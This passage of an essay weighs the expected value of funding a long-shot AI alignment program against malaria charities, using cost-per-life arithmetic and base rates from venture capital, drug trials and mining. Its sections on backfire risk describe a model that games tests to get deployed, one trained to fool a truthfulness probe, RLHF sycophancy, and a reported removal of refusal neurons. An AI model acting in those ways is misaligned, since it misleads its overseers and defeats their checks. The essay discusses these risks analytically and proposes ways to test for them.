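According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties and partly because it thinks its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. It does discount some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the case for treatment depends mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the curse to such discounts would partly count the same doubt twice.

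The same risk applies to the worked grant. A cut as large as the one from 5.2 to 1.8 would lower its chance of making the difference from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 70,000, and a cut as large as GiveWell's would lower it to about 1 in 190,000. But a funder who has already lowered Christiano's 10% to about 2% by averaging it with much lower figures has made a cut of roughly this size and shouldn't automatically make another.

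Coefficient Giving uses judgment to account for this problem. It notes that an uncertain estimate isn't always too high, but it suspects that its own models err towards optimism, which can still be a reason to prefer a safer grant. Even a funder who doesn't mind risk can agree, because in the example of the 20 agendas, the better-studied one has the higher expected value once the funder corrects the estimates.

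## Whether the bet pays counting only people alive today

An AI takeover could kill the about 8.2 billion people alive now, which is a reason to fund AI safety work even if future people don't count. Critics often assume that the work makes sense only if trillions of future people do count. If that were true, a funder who doubts those numbers, or who sees no loss in people never being born, could ignore the grant in the worked example.

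### About $3 a life

The worked grant lowers takeover risk by 1 in 25,000. If a takeover would kill everyone, the expected number of lives saved is

8.2 billion × 1/25,000 = 328,000,

which comes to about $3 each.

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, the best global health charities save a life for $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) to $5,500 (malaria nets). These are averages for money that GiveWell directed to them from 2022 to 2024. At about $5,000 per life, $1 million saves 200 people, so on paper the grant in the worked example does 1,640 times as much good.

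The estimate for nets is more reliable. GiveWell describes the evidence for them as exceptionally strong, with many high-quality studies. But an ordinary correction for this difference wouldn't close the gap. If a funder multiplied the grant's benefit by 0.13, as GiveWell does for deworming, saving a life would still cost only about $23.

The gap closes only if several assumptions are wrong in the same direction. The easiest to dispute is that a takeover kills everyone, since AI systems could escape human control and leave many people alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says it is far from certain that misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. The program's odds of success could also be a tenth of Christiano's figure, or someone else might be very likely to find the method anyway. The table applies these changes cumulatively.

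| Change | Expected lives saved by $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 328,000 | $3 |
| A takeover kills a quarter of people, not everyone | 82,000 | $12 |
| The program has a 1% chance of success, not 10% | 8,200 | $122 |
| The chance that nobody else would have had the method in time is 4%, not 40% | 820 | $1,220 |
| Takeover risk is 5%, not 20% | 205 | $4,900 |

After all four changes, the grant is about as cost-effective as a top health charity. If it were also the last $1 million of the program's budget, and benefits grew with the square root of spending, saving a life would cost about $9,700, more than at the health charity. No single row is absurd, but a funder would reach the bottom of the table only by being pessimistic about everything at once. The table also leaves out harm to people who survive a takeover and live under AI control.

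### The break-even point

A grant of $1 million matches a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if it saves 200 lives in expectation. When the catastrophe would kill everyone, the grant needs to avert it with a probability of only

200 / 8.2 billion = 1 in 41 million.

GiveWell's lowest and highest costs per life give 1 in 29 million and 1 in 45 million.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes little difference, even though health charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) converts GiveWell's estimates into roughly $100 per year of life, and Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. With those figures, the break-even chance is 1 in 33 million.

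These odds are far below Lewis's threshold of one in a million. A $1 million grant with exactly a one in a million chance would save 8,200 people in expectation, at $122 each. A grant of the same size with a 1 in 20 million chance would save 410, at about $2,400 each. That is still a lower cost per life than any charity on GiveWell's list, though the odds are well below Lewis's threshold. A funder who ignores future people can still end up paying for a very small probability because the stakes are large, so counting only the living doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging.

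Counting only people alive today caps the payoff at 8.2 billion lives, so a mugger can't keep making up for worse odds by promising more. At the odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal conceded, $1 million would save less than a millionth of a life in expectation.

Some people accept this arithmetic and still give to malaria charities. One donor assumed a 6% risk that AI destroys the world. He supposed that some measures could remove a tenth of that risk, that people had a 10% chance of identifying them, and that they then had a 10% chance of carrying them out. That gave

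8 billion × 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 480,000 lives.

At $4,000 per life, the price he used for malaria nets, such work would be worth up to $1.92 billion. He gave to the malaria charity because he thought the last two factors were far too optimistic, since engineering ideas rarely work the first time and governments and companies would have to cooperate. A reader found it odd that the donor thought AI would probably turn out fine but was almost certain that nobody could help if it didn't. The reader thought such certainty would require a more detailed model of the danger than anyone had written.

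### The case for governments

Thornley, who warned that AI safety work can be a Pascal's mugging, also thinks that governments should pay for much more of it, for reasons that don't depend on future generations. The usual argument from the distant future is that losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would require governments to impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They instead use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

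They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. (The first two are his estimates for existential catastrophes, which is a narrower category.) If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

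1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

That is about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. With a world population under 9 billion, at least five-ninths of people would die, so an American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is about 1%. This is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a price on reducing that risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

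Shulman and Thornley propose measures including better vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

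Americans already alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that reduction, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

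The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This claim rests on judgment rather than measurement. It does seem modest, since 0.1 percentage points is only about a twentieth of the risk they assume for the decade. But under all the cautious assumptions, a reduction of 0.05 points would lower the benefit to $323 billion, and the measures would fail the cost-benefit test.

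The worked grant would pass this test easily. By the same method, its 0.004 points would be worth about $26 billion to Americans, and $1 million would be well spent at any chance above about 1 in 650 million. This bar is far lower than GiveWell's because the US government values an American life at 1,400 times what a good health charity needs to save one. At the break-even point, each American would pay a third of a cent to reduce their personal risk by less than one in a billion. Agencies usually derive their figures from what people will pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and assume that the amount shrinks in proportion to the risk. Passing a standard government test therefore doesn't prove that a probability is large enough to take seriously.

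Shulman and Thornley still think concern for future generations could justify some extra spending. If Americans cared enough to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding most of what reduces existential risk. The best measures would pass the test, and later ones would achieve less because they overlap with those already funded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the second chance, they would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

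### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude. He criticizes models that count the distant future, such as a 2013 calculation by Bostrom in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

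Thorstad replies that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to stay below about 2 in a million, while many people who make these arguments put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

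Thorstad also thinks that these models leave out background risk, since people who escape one catastrophe may die in another. His example is a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumes that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove 1% of the biological risk. In their most favourable model, saving a year of life costs between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad finds that if humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. Correcting for control over distant centuries as well raises it to between $250 and $1,000, which is more than the $100 he uses for global health.

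The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad accepts that the large estimates would hold if this were true, but he doubts that it is. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, which condenses another of his papers, describes what he considers the best argument for the hypothesis, an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, societies accept more danger while they are growing and spend more on safety once they are rich, so risk rises and then falls. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption. If new technology is the main source of danger, getting richer is not a strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

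A funder who counts only people alive today doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a background risk of 20% per century shortens the average person's remaining 40 years by less than 5%. For these people, a higher takeover risk makes a successful program more valuable because there is more risk to remove, whereas in the models of the distant future, high risk makes averting any one catastrophe less valuable because another will probably follow.

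But if we don't count future people, the cost of reducing the risk matters far more. The next table compares several estimates by the same standard, generously assuming that each catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is their lower bound for AI safety, and the biosecurity row uses the highest risk in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable model.

| Estimate | Chance of averting catastrophe per $1 million | Cost per life |
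|---|---|---|
| Worked grant | 1 in 25,000 | $3 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points for $400 billion | 1 in 80 million | $9,800 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion | 1 in 100 million | $12,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points for $400 billion | 1 in 400 million | $49,000 |
| Biosecurity, 1% of a 2% risk for $250 billion | 1 in 1.25 billion | $152,000 |

Only the grant in the worked example is more cost-effective than a charity that saves a life for $5,000. The others would be good value for a government that pays $7 million per life saved, but a philanthropist who counts only living people should prefer malaria nets.

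The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI safety. Most of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion goes to expensive biological defences, and at most $10 billion goes to AI. If the AI work produced a quarter of their cautious 0.1 points, it would cost slightly less than $5,000 per life. A small program can also achieve more per dollar than an enormous one, because it can start with the best opportunities. Still, the gap of more than three thousandfold between the first row and the next is a reason to distrust the first. That row depends on the stipulation that $100 million buys a 0.4-point reduction in takeover risk. If the 0.4-point reduction is right, the budget could rise to about $164 billion before malaria nets became the better choice.

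### What delay would cost the living

Advanced AI might also save people who are alive today, and anything that delays it has a cost. Bostrom's 2026 paper works this out for existing people only. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy whenever

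(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, since the options aren't limited to now and never. In his simplest version, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is about eight months if the research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about two and a half years if it removes half. If the risk starts at 5% and a tenth is removed each year, it is best not to wait. In more elaborate versions, it is often best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn most once they can test the real system.

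Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse counting only people alive today as the whole truth, but thinks it worth examining as one part of a more complex view.

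The criticism is fair when applied to the simplest calculation, which treats a life 35 times as long as 35 times as good. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Later versions of his calculation account for this by giving extra years less weight. His argument is about when to develop superintelligence, so it gives no reason to neglect research that makes superintelligence safer without delaying it.

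The break-even chance stays close to 1 in 41 million even if everyone saved from a takeover could live for 1,400 years, because a child saved from malaria could live to see superintelligence too. A funder who counts the extra centuries for the worked grant has to count most of them for the child as well. Counting them only for the grant would make it seem 35 times as valuable.

Delay could still cancel the benefit. The whole program's 0.4-point reduction in risk would save about 33 million lives in expectation, roughly the number of people who now die in 193 days. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a program that delayed it by more than about six months could cause more deaths than it prevented. ARC's plan doesn't require such a delay, and if existing methods failed, having a replacement ready would shorten any pause developers then had to make.

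## Whether the research could do harm, and whether the harms cancel the benefits

The estimate that the worked grant saves 328,000 lives in expectation assumes that ARC's research can only lower takeover risk, but research meant to lower a risk can also raise it. According to one old reply to Pascal, this possibility is a reason to dismiss all long shots, because every tiny chance of an enormous benefit is matched by an equal chance of an equally enormous harm, and the two cancel.

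### When opposite chances cancel

The reply grew out of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot made this objection when he remarked that an imam could argue for Islam in the same way. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Craig Duncan (2018) examines the boldest version, which holds that any chance at all of a god who favours sceptics defeats the wager.

Duncan thinks this version fails. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, of which one is white and the rest are black. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet it would be absurd to pick the second. To make the probabilities count, Duncan replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite number, H. The advantage of Christian belief over unbelief is then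 roughly

H × (chance of a Christian-favouring god − chance of a sceptic-favouring god).

If the research could do either good or harm of size H, the two cancel only if they are equally likely. When H is large enough, even the difference between a 2 in 100,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance decides whether the research is worth doing.

Duncan doesn't claim that the two gods are equally likely. He allows that scripture slightly supports the Christian-favouring god, but he also thinks that a god who provides too little evidence is a bit less unjust if he rewards people for withholding belief than if he rewards them for believing anyway. Nobody can weigh these two considerations precisely enough to say which god is likelier, so he concludes that the wager has no answer. This differs from cancellation because the expected value is zero if the chances cancel, but could be enormous in either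 direction if nobody can compare them.

The benefits and harms of ARC's research would cancel only if its chance of causing a takeover equaled its 1 in 250 chance of preventing one. ARC's researchers chose their problem because they think a solution would lower the risk, and they can explain how. This is some evidence that the research helps, and a funder who knew nothing about the research might assume the two chances were equal without it. Anyone who thinks the harms are just as large therefore has to explain where they come from.

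### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains when a person may ignore the unknown effects of an act. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and one of those children could become a murderous dictator. The actual effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total would on average be about 80 units from zero. But for every story in which helping the old lady produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects have an expected value of zero, so a person can decide based on the foreseeable ones.

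In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one act will have better long-run effects and different reasons to think the alternative will, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is funding malaria nets. Saving a child also changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

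The distinction is still useful for alignment research. A funder can ignore how a grant to ARC will change who meets whom at conferences, but has to consider whether ARC's results might speed up AI or make developers overconfident, because there are specific arguments for expecting both. Malaria nets raise similar questions, so a funder who rejects ARC because of these possible harms should apply the same standard to nets.

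### Faster capabilities and the dispute over human feedback

The main historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch.

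*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that research. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. A working version let people study real failures. It also provided techniques needed for more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano also considered the harm of speeding up AI, and made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers cause only a small part of AI progress because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

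Oliver Habryka, a critic of the work, answered that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access, and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He saw only a modest difference between an OpenAI model trained on examples and its successor trained with RLHF. Other commenters noted that the two models might also have had different training data, which would make the comparison less informative.

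The disagreement shrank once they compared numbers. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5% of it. Christiano was probably willing to accept that, and estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AI timelines would have been one to four weeks longer. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI.

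Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, later gave the critics some support. A commenter called the chatbot "economically unviable" and cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, RLHF made a large commercial difference.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral, and if they wouldn't have, its effect on capabilities made it harmful. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that we have to compare a harm with the benefits. He is right, but if someone else would have built RLHF a year later, his work brought both the safety benefits and the commercial ones forward by a year, so he can't discount only the harm. In his view, the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work that well with GPT-3, which suggests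 that some of the safety benefits came late.

The harm from speeding up AI by a few weeks depends on how much safer the world would have become in that time. If each extra year of preparation lowers takeover risk by 1 percentage point, speeding up AI by three days adds less than 0.01 points to the risk, and speeding it up by four weeks adds about 0.08. If each extra year lowers the risk by 5 points, four weeks adds 0.38 points, almost as much as ARC's whole program is meant to remove.

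Christiano thinks avoiding RLHF would have gained less than this suggests. In his view, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster when they noticed, and he expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are close to dangerous. A commenter objected that people could use the extra time to decide not to rush.

ARC's research doesn't have such an obvious commercial use, but it could still improve capabilities. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that a good explanation of a chess program should reveal when the program isn't trying to win, and which changes would make it try. Developers could use the same information to get more work out of a model. Another commenter claims to have found and removed the neurons behind a large model's refusals by reading its weights directly, and keeps the code private because of what it could do. Outsiders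 can't readily check the claim, but it illustrates how understanding a model could help someone disable its safeguards.

### False assurance

Training on human approval can make a model look better than it is. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists sycophancy, or insincere agreement with users, among the behaviours of larger RLHF models. It also cites a simulated robotic hand from the 2017 RLHF experiments that learned to appear to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. A company that sees behaviour that looks this good may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

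In 2023 Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study their problems. He argued that if RLHF didn't exist, developers would hide the same superficial faults with cruder methods. He thought it unreasonably optimistic to expect such faults to force companies into deeper fixes. This is a good answer if the alternative to RLHF is another cosmetic method, but a weaker one if the alternative is a delay.

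Christiano's more recent worry that penalties only teach models to avoid being penalised makes this danger look more serious. He adds that an AI with ambitious long-term goals might look more aligned than current models, because it would know when people were testing it and do whatever got it deployed as widely as possible.

Even an accurate test can do harm if it replaces caution. Suppose a developer without a test would shelve nine out of ten dangerous models because they seem suspicious. If the developer adopts a test that catches eight out of ten, and releases every model that passes, it will release twice as many dangerous models.

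### When partial success is worse than failure

Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable. A commenter on Christiano's RLHF post imagines a language model that is rewarded when a probe of its internal activity indicates that it is telling the truth. The model may learn to get a positive reading from the probe without becoming truthful. A second model trained only to copy the first one's answers would give the same answers, but its training would not have rewarded it for fooling the probe.

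ARC eventually wants to train models against predictions of their behaviour, so it could face this problem. Christiano suggests using the method to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model tries to take over, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. He suggests asking instead what a big investigation would find after people had shut down all the AI systems, but says that even this would be "far from bulletproof". If ARC got no further than this, developers who trained on the estimate might eliminate only the takeover attempts that people could detect, which would otherwise have served as warnings.

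Full success would address the problem, because a complete explanation has to include any hidden motive that affects what the model does. The danger comes from developers using a method before its explanations are complete. They could reduce that danger by using an incomplete method only to monitor models, never to train them. The support for this harm is a thought experiment and a limitation that Christiano acknowledges, so it is more speculative than the harm from faster capabilities.

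### Talent and money drawn from surer work

Christiano himself makes one of the main arguments against projects like ARC. He thinks that developers could cause an AI takeover by applying sound methods badly, so by default a technical person should try to reduce that risk. He also thinks people could push existing methods much harder.

He thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, but he would still put a bit of effort into the best ideas for fundamentally new methods. If existing methods fail, he expects immediate threats to take up most of people's attention, so work done beforehand could be hard to replace.

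Lost opportunities don't always count as a backfire. If $1 million given to ARC lowers takeover risk by 0.004 points and the same money would have lowered it by 0.005 elsewhere, the funder has made a worse choice but still reduced the risk. The whole program would raise the risk only if it took enough resources from better work. If all its money and staff came from projects that would have cut the risk by 0.5 points, ARC's cut of 0.4 would leave the risk 0.1 points higher. If only half came from such projects, the risk would still be 0.15 points lower.

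### The break-even sum

Christiano's 0.4 points is a net estimate, but suppose it covers only the benefits. If ARC's program also has a 10% chance of adding 4 points to takeover risk, the expected harm is

0.10 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points,

and the program breaks even. The table varies the chance of that harm. It assumes that the worked grant is responsible for a hundredth of the harm as well as a hundredth of the benefit, and that a takeover kills all 8.2 billion people.

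| Chance of adding 4 points | Program's net effect on takeover risk | Grant's net effect on takeover risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 points | −0.004 points | 328,000 saved |
| 5% | −0.20 points | −0.002 points | 164,000 saved |
| 8% | −0.08 points | −0.0008 points | 65,600 saved |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | +0.08 points | +0.0008 points | 65,600 lost |
| 20% | +0.40 points | +0.004 points | 328,000 lost |

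Few people could tell an 8% chance of backfire from a 12% chance, but that difference determines whether the grant saves or loses lives in expectation. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when it is uncertain whether an action will do more good than harm.

A 10% chance of adding 4 percentage points to takeover risk looks too pessimistic for ARC, though. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 1 point, faster capabilities alone would do that much harm only if ARC brought dangerous AI forward by four years. False assurance could do that much harm more easily, but only if many developers trusted the method, which is unlikely unless ARC makes a lot of progress. If the chance of backfire were 1%, the same expected harm would require an increase of 40 points, enough to raise takeover risk from 20% to 60%.

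If the program is less likely to succeed, less expected harm is needed to cancel the benefit. At a 1% chance of success instead of 10%, the expected benefit falls to 0.04 points, which a 1% chance of adding 4 points is enough to cancel. A failed program may also do less harm, but not necessarily in proportion, because it can still publish a result that speeds up AI.

### Why venture investors can ignore these harms

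*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* compares giving to venture capital, as Karnofsky does, and to prospecting for gold. A commenter objects that a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold, but a philanthropist can accidentally make an existential catastrophe more likely.

Under limited liability, shareholders generally lose no more than they put in, however much damage their company does. Suppose a $1 million investment is equally likely to create $100 million of value or do $100 million of damage. An investor who owned the whole company and could keep all the value it created would expect a profit of $49 million, which is a 50% chance of $100 million less the $1 million invested. A philanthropist who counts everyone's gains and losses would expect no net benefit, even before subtracting the $1 million. If both outcomes were ten times as large, the investor would expect a much larger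 profit, but the philanthropist would still expect no net benefit.

A philanthropist can write off grants that achieve nothing, but has to subtract the damage done by grants that backfire from the good done by the rest. A funder who skips Karnofsky's question about how much damage a project could do could end up with a portfolio that does more harm than good, even if it includes one great success.

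### Evidence that a program helps

Researchers could test whether a method mainly improves capabilities by training the same base model with and without it and comparing both usefulness and safety. Such a comparison would have helped settle how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. For ARC, it would be a good sign if its explanations exposed dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses, while giving developers little help in making models more capable.

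To test for false assurance, researchers need to study people's decisions as well as the method. They could plant hidden flaws in a set of models and ask developers which ones they would release, with and without ARC's method. If the method helps, developers who use it should release fewer of the flawed models. To check for harm from partial success, researchers could train models against ARC's predictions and then examine them with a detector that played no part in the training. A funder can also ask ARC's recruits what they would have worked on otherwise.

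One good test could greatly change the break-even calculation. Suppose a funder starts with a 10% chance that ARC's program will add 4 points to takeover risk. Suppose also that a program that would add this risk passes the test 20% of the time, and any other program passes 80% of the time. If ARC's program passes, the chance of backfire falls to about 2.7% and the expected harm to 0.11 points. With the benefit still at 0.4 points, the grant in the worked example would have a net effect of about 1 in 34,000. If the program fails, the chance of backfire rises to about 31% and the expected harm to 1.2 points, which is three times the benefit, so the funder should stop paying.

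## Industries that accept low odds

Karnofsky modelled hits-based giving on venture capital, where investors expect most of their bets to fail. Drug and mining companies also pay for projects that will probably fail, often at odds no better than those of a long-shot alignment program. All three industries, unlike alignment funders, have records of how often their projects succeed.

### Venture capital

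The best-known figures come from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in many venture funds and shared data on just over 7,000 investments those funds made from 1985 to 2014. *In praise of failure*, by Benedict Evans, reports that around half of the investments returned less than the funds had put in. Only 6% returned at least ten times the investment, but these produced 60% of the total return. If a fund with that mix doubled its money, then without the returns from its big winners it would have lost a fifth of what it invested.

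The best funds lost money on more of their deals than other funds did, but made up for it with larger successes. In funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, the deals that returned over ten times averaged 64.3 times the investment. In funds that returned three to five times, such deals averaged 26.7 times.

These figures cover only funds that Horsley Bridge chose to back, which may be better than average. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* notes that comprehensive data on venture returns are hard to get. Correlation Ventures studied over 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, and *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014) reports that 65% of them failed to return the money invested. The firm's later analysis, *The Markets Are Great... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (2019), reports that almost two-thirds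 of financings in the previous decade lost money and less than 4% returned ten times or more.

Accepting low odds doesn't guarantee a good return. According to a 2026 article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, roughly 90% of early-stage venture investors fail to beat a fund tracking the Nasdaq stock index after fees. Venture capital is therefore a good precedent for tolerating failure, but it gives little reason to expect that the successes will make up for the failures.

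### Drug development

Biomedtracker, a commercial database, covers 10,954 programs from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, puts the chance that a program entering human trials ends in approval at 6.7%. The drug has to pass three phases of trials and then a regulator's review:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067.

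Phase II has the lowest pass rate, at 28%. The overall chance of success ranges from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. A typical new cancer drug is about as likely to succeed as an alignment program with a 5% chance. Drug companies still had 9,036 cancer programs in 2026, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

Earlier versions of the Biomedtracker analysis gave 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9%. Some of the decline may reflect better decisions, because companies now look for signs in Phase I that a drug works and drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. The share that passes Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry have since held steady.

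Published estimates also differ because researchers count different things. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average success rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022, about twice Biomedtracker's figure. They counted each active ingredient once and considered only its first approval. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, they count one success in one attempt, while Biomedtracker counts one in four. They also left out the small biotech firms that other studies include.

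The companies' approval rates ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to a reported 22.8% at Amgen, although the paper's own counts for Amgen, 13 approvals from 95 ingredients, give 13.7%. AbbVie had the lowest rate but also the most lucrative drug, the arthritis treatment Humira, which brought in nearly $200 billion from 2002 to 2023.

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), which used data on over 21,000 compounds, warns that industry-curated databases may suffer from selection bias. Researchers' estimates of the average success rate differ by a factor of two, even with thousands of finished programs to count.

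### Mineral exploration

The odds in mining depend even more on where the counting starts. According to Resources Victoria's *What Does Minerals Exploration Involve* (2020), a government guide that credits the Fraser Institute, 500 to 1,000 early explorations lead to 100 targets for advanced exploration, 10 development projects and one working mine, a success rate of 0.1 to 0.2%. Mines Magazine gives similar odds for minerals in general, but says that finding one gold deposit of at least 4 million ounces takes about 10,000 investigations.

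Richard Schodde of MinEx Consulting reviewed 3,500 discoveries of gold, base metals and uranium from 1950 to 2013, and The Northern Miner's *PDAC* reports that 45% had become mines. These deposits had already passed the stages at which most prospects fail. Yet Canadian Mining Journal's *Canadian research program seeks to transform our understanding of how orebodies form* puts the chance that a discovery becomes a mine at around one in a million. The two figures must rest on very different definitions of "discovery". Alignment researchers' odds are hard to compare for the same reason.

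Mining companies can accept odds of 1 in 1,000 because they invest in stages. They look at many sites cheaply, drill the promising ones, and continue only if the drilling finds enough ore. RM@Schools' *Mineral Exploration* describes the later stages, including environmental assessments and public consultations that can take another five years.

Some invented costs show how much this saves. Suppose a first look costs $50,000, drilling costs $1 million and a development study costs $20 million. Taking 1,000 prospects through the funnel then costs

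1,000 × $50,000 + 100 × $1 million + 10 × $20 million = $350 million

for one mine. A company that committed to all three stages for every prospect would spend about $21 billion, or 60 times as much, to find the same mine.

Stages would help an alignment funder too, though less dramatically. ARC, for example, may find out within a year that its program won't work. Suppose the program spends $20 million of its $100 million in the first year, has a 10% chance of success, and would reveal half of its possible failures by the end of that year. The funder then stops early 45% of the time, and the expected cost is

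0.45 × $20 million + 0.55 × $100 million = $64 million.

The program's chance of making a difference is still 1 in 250, so each $1 million of expected spending has a 1 in 16,000 chance, up from 1 in 25,000 for the worked grant. The funder gets this improvement only if it stops when the evidence turns bad and does not stop a program that would have succeeded.

### Thirty programs at once

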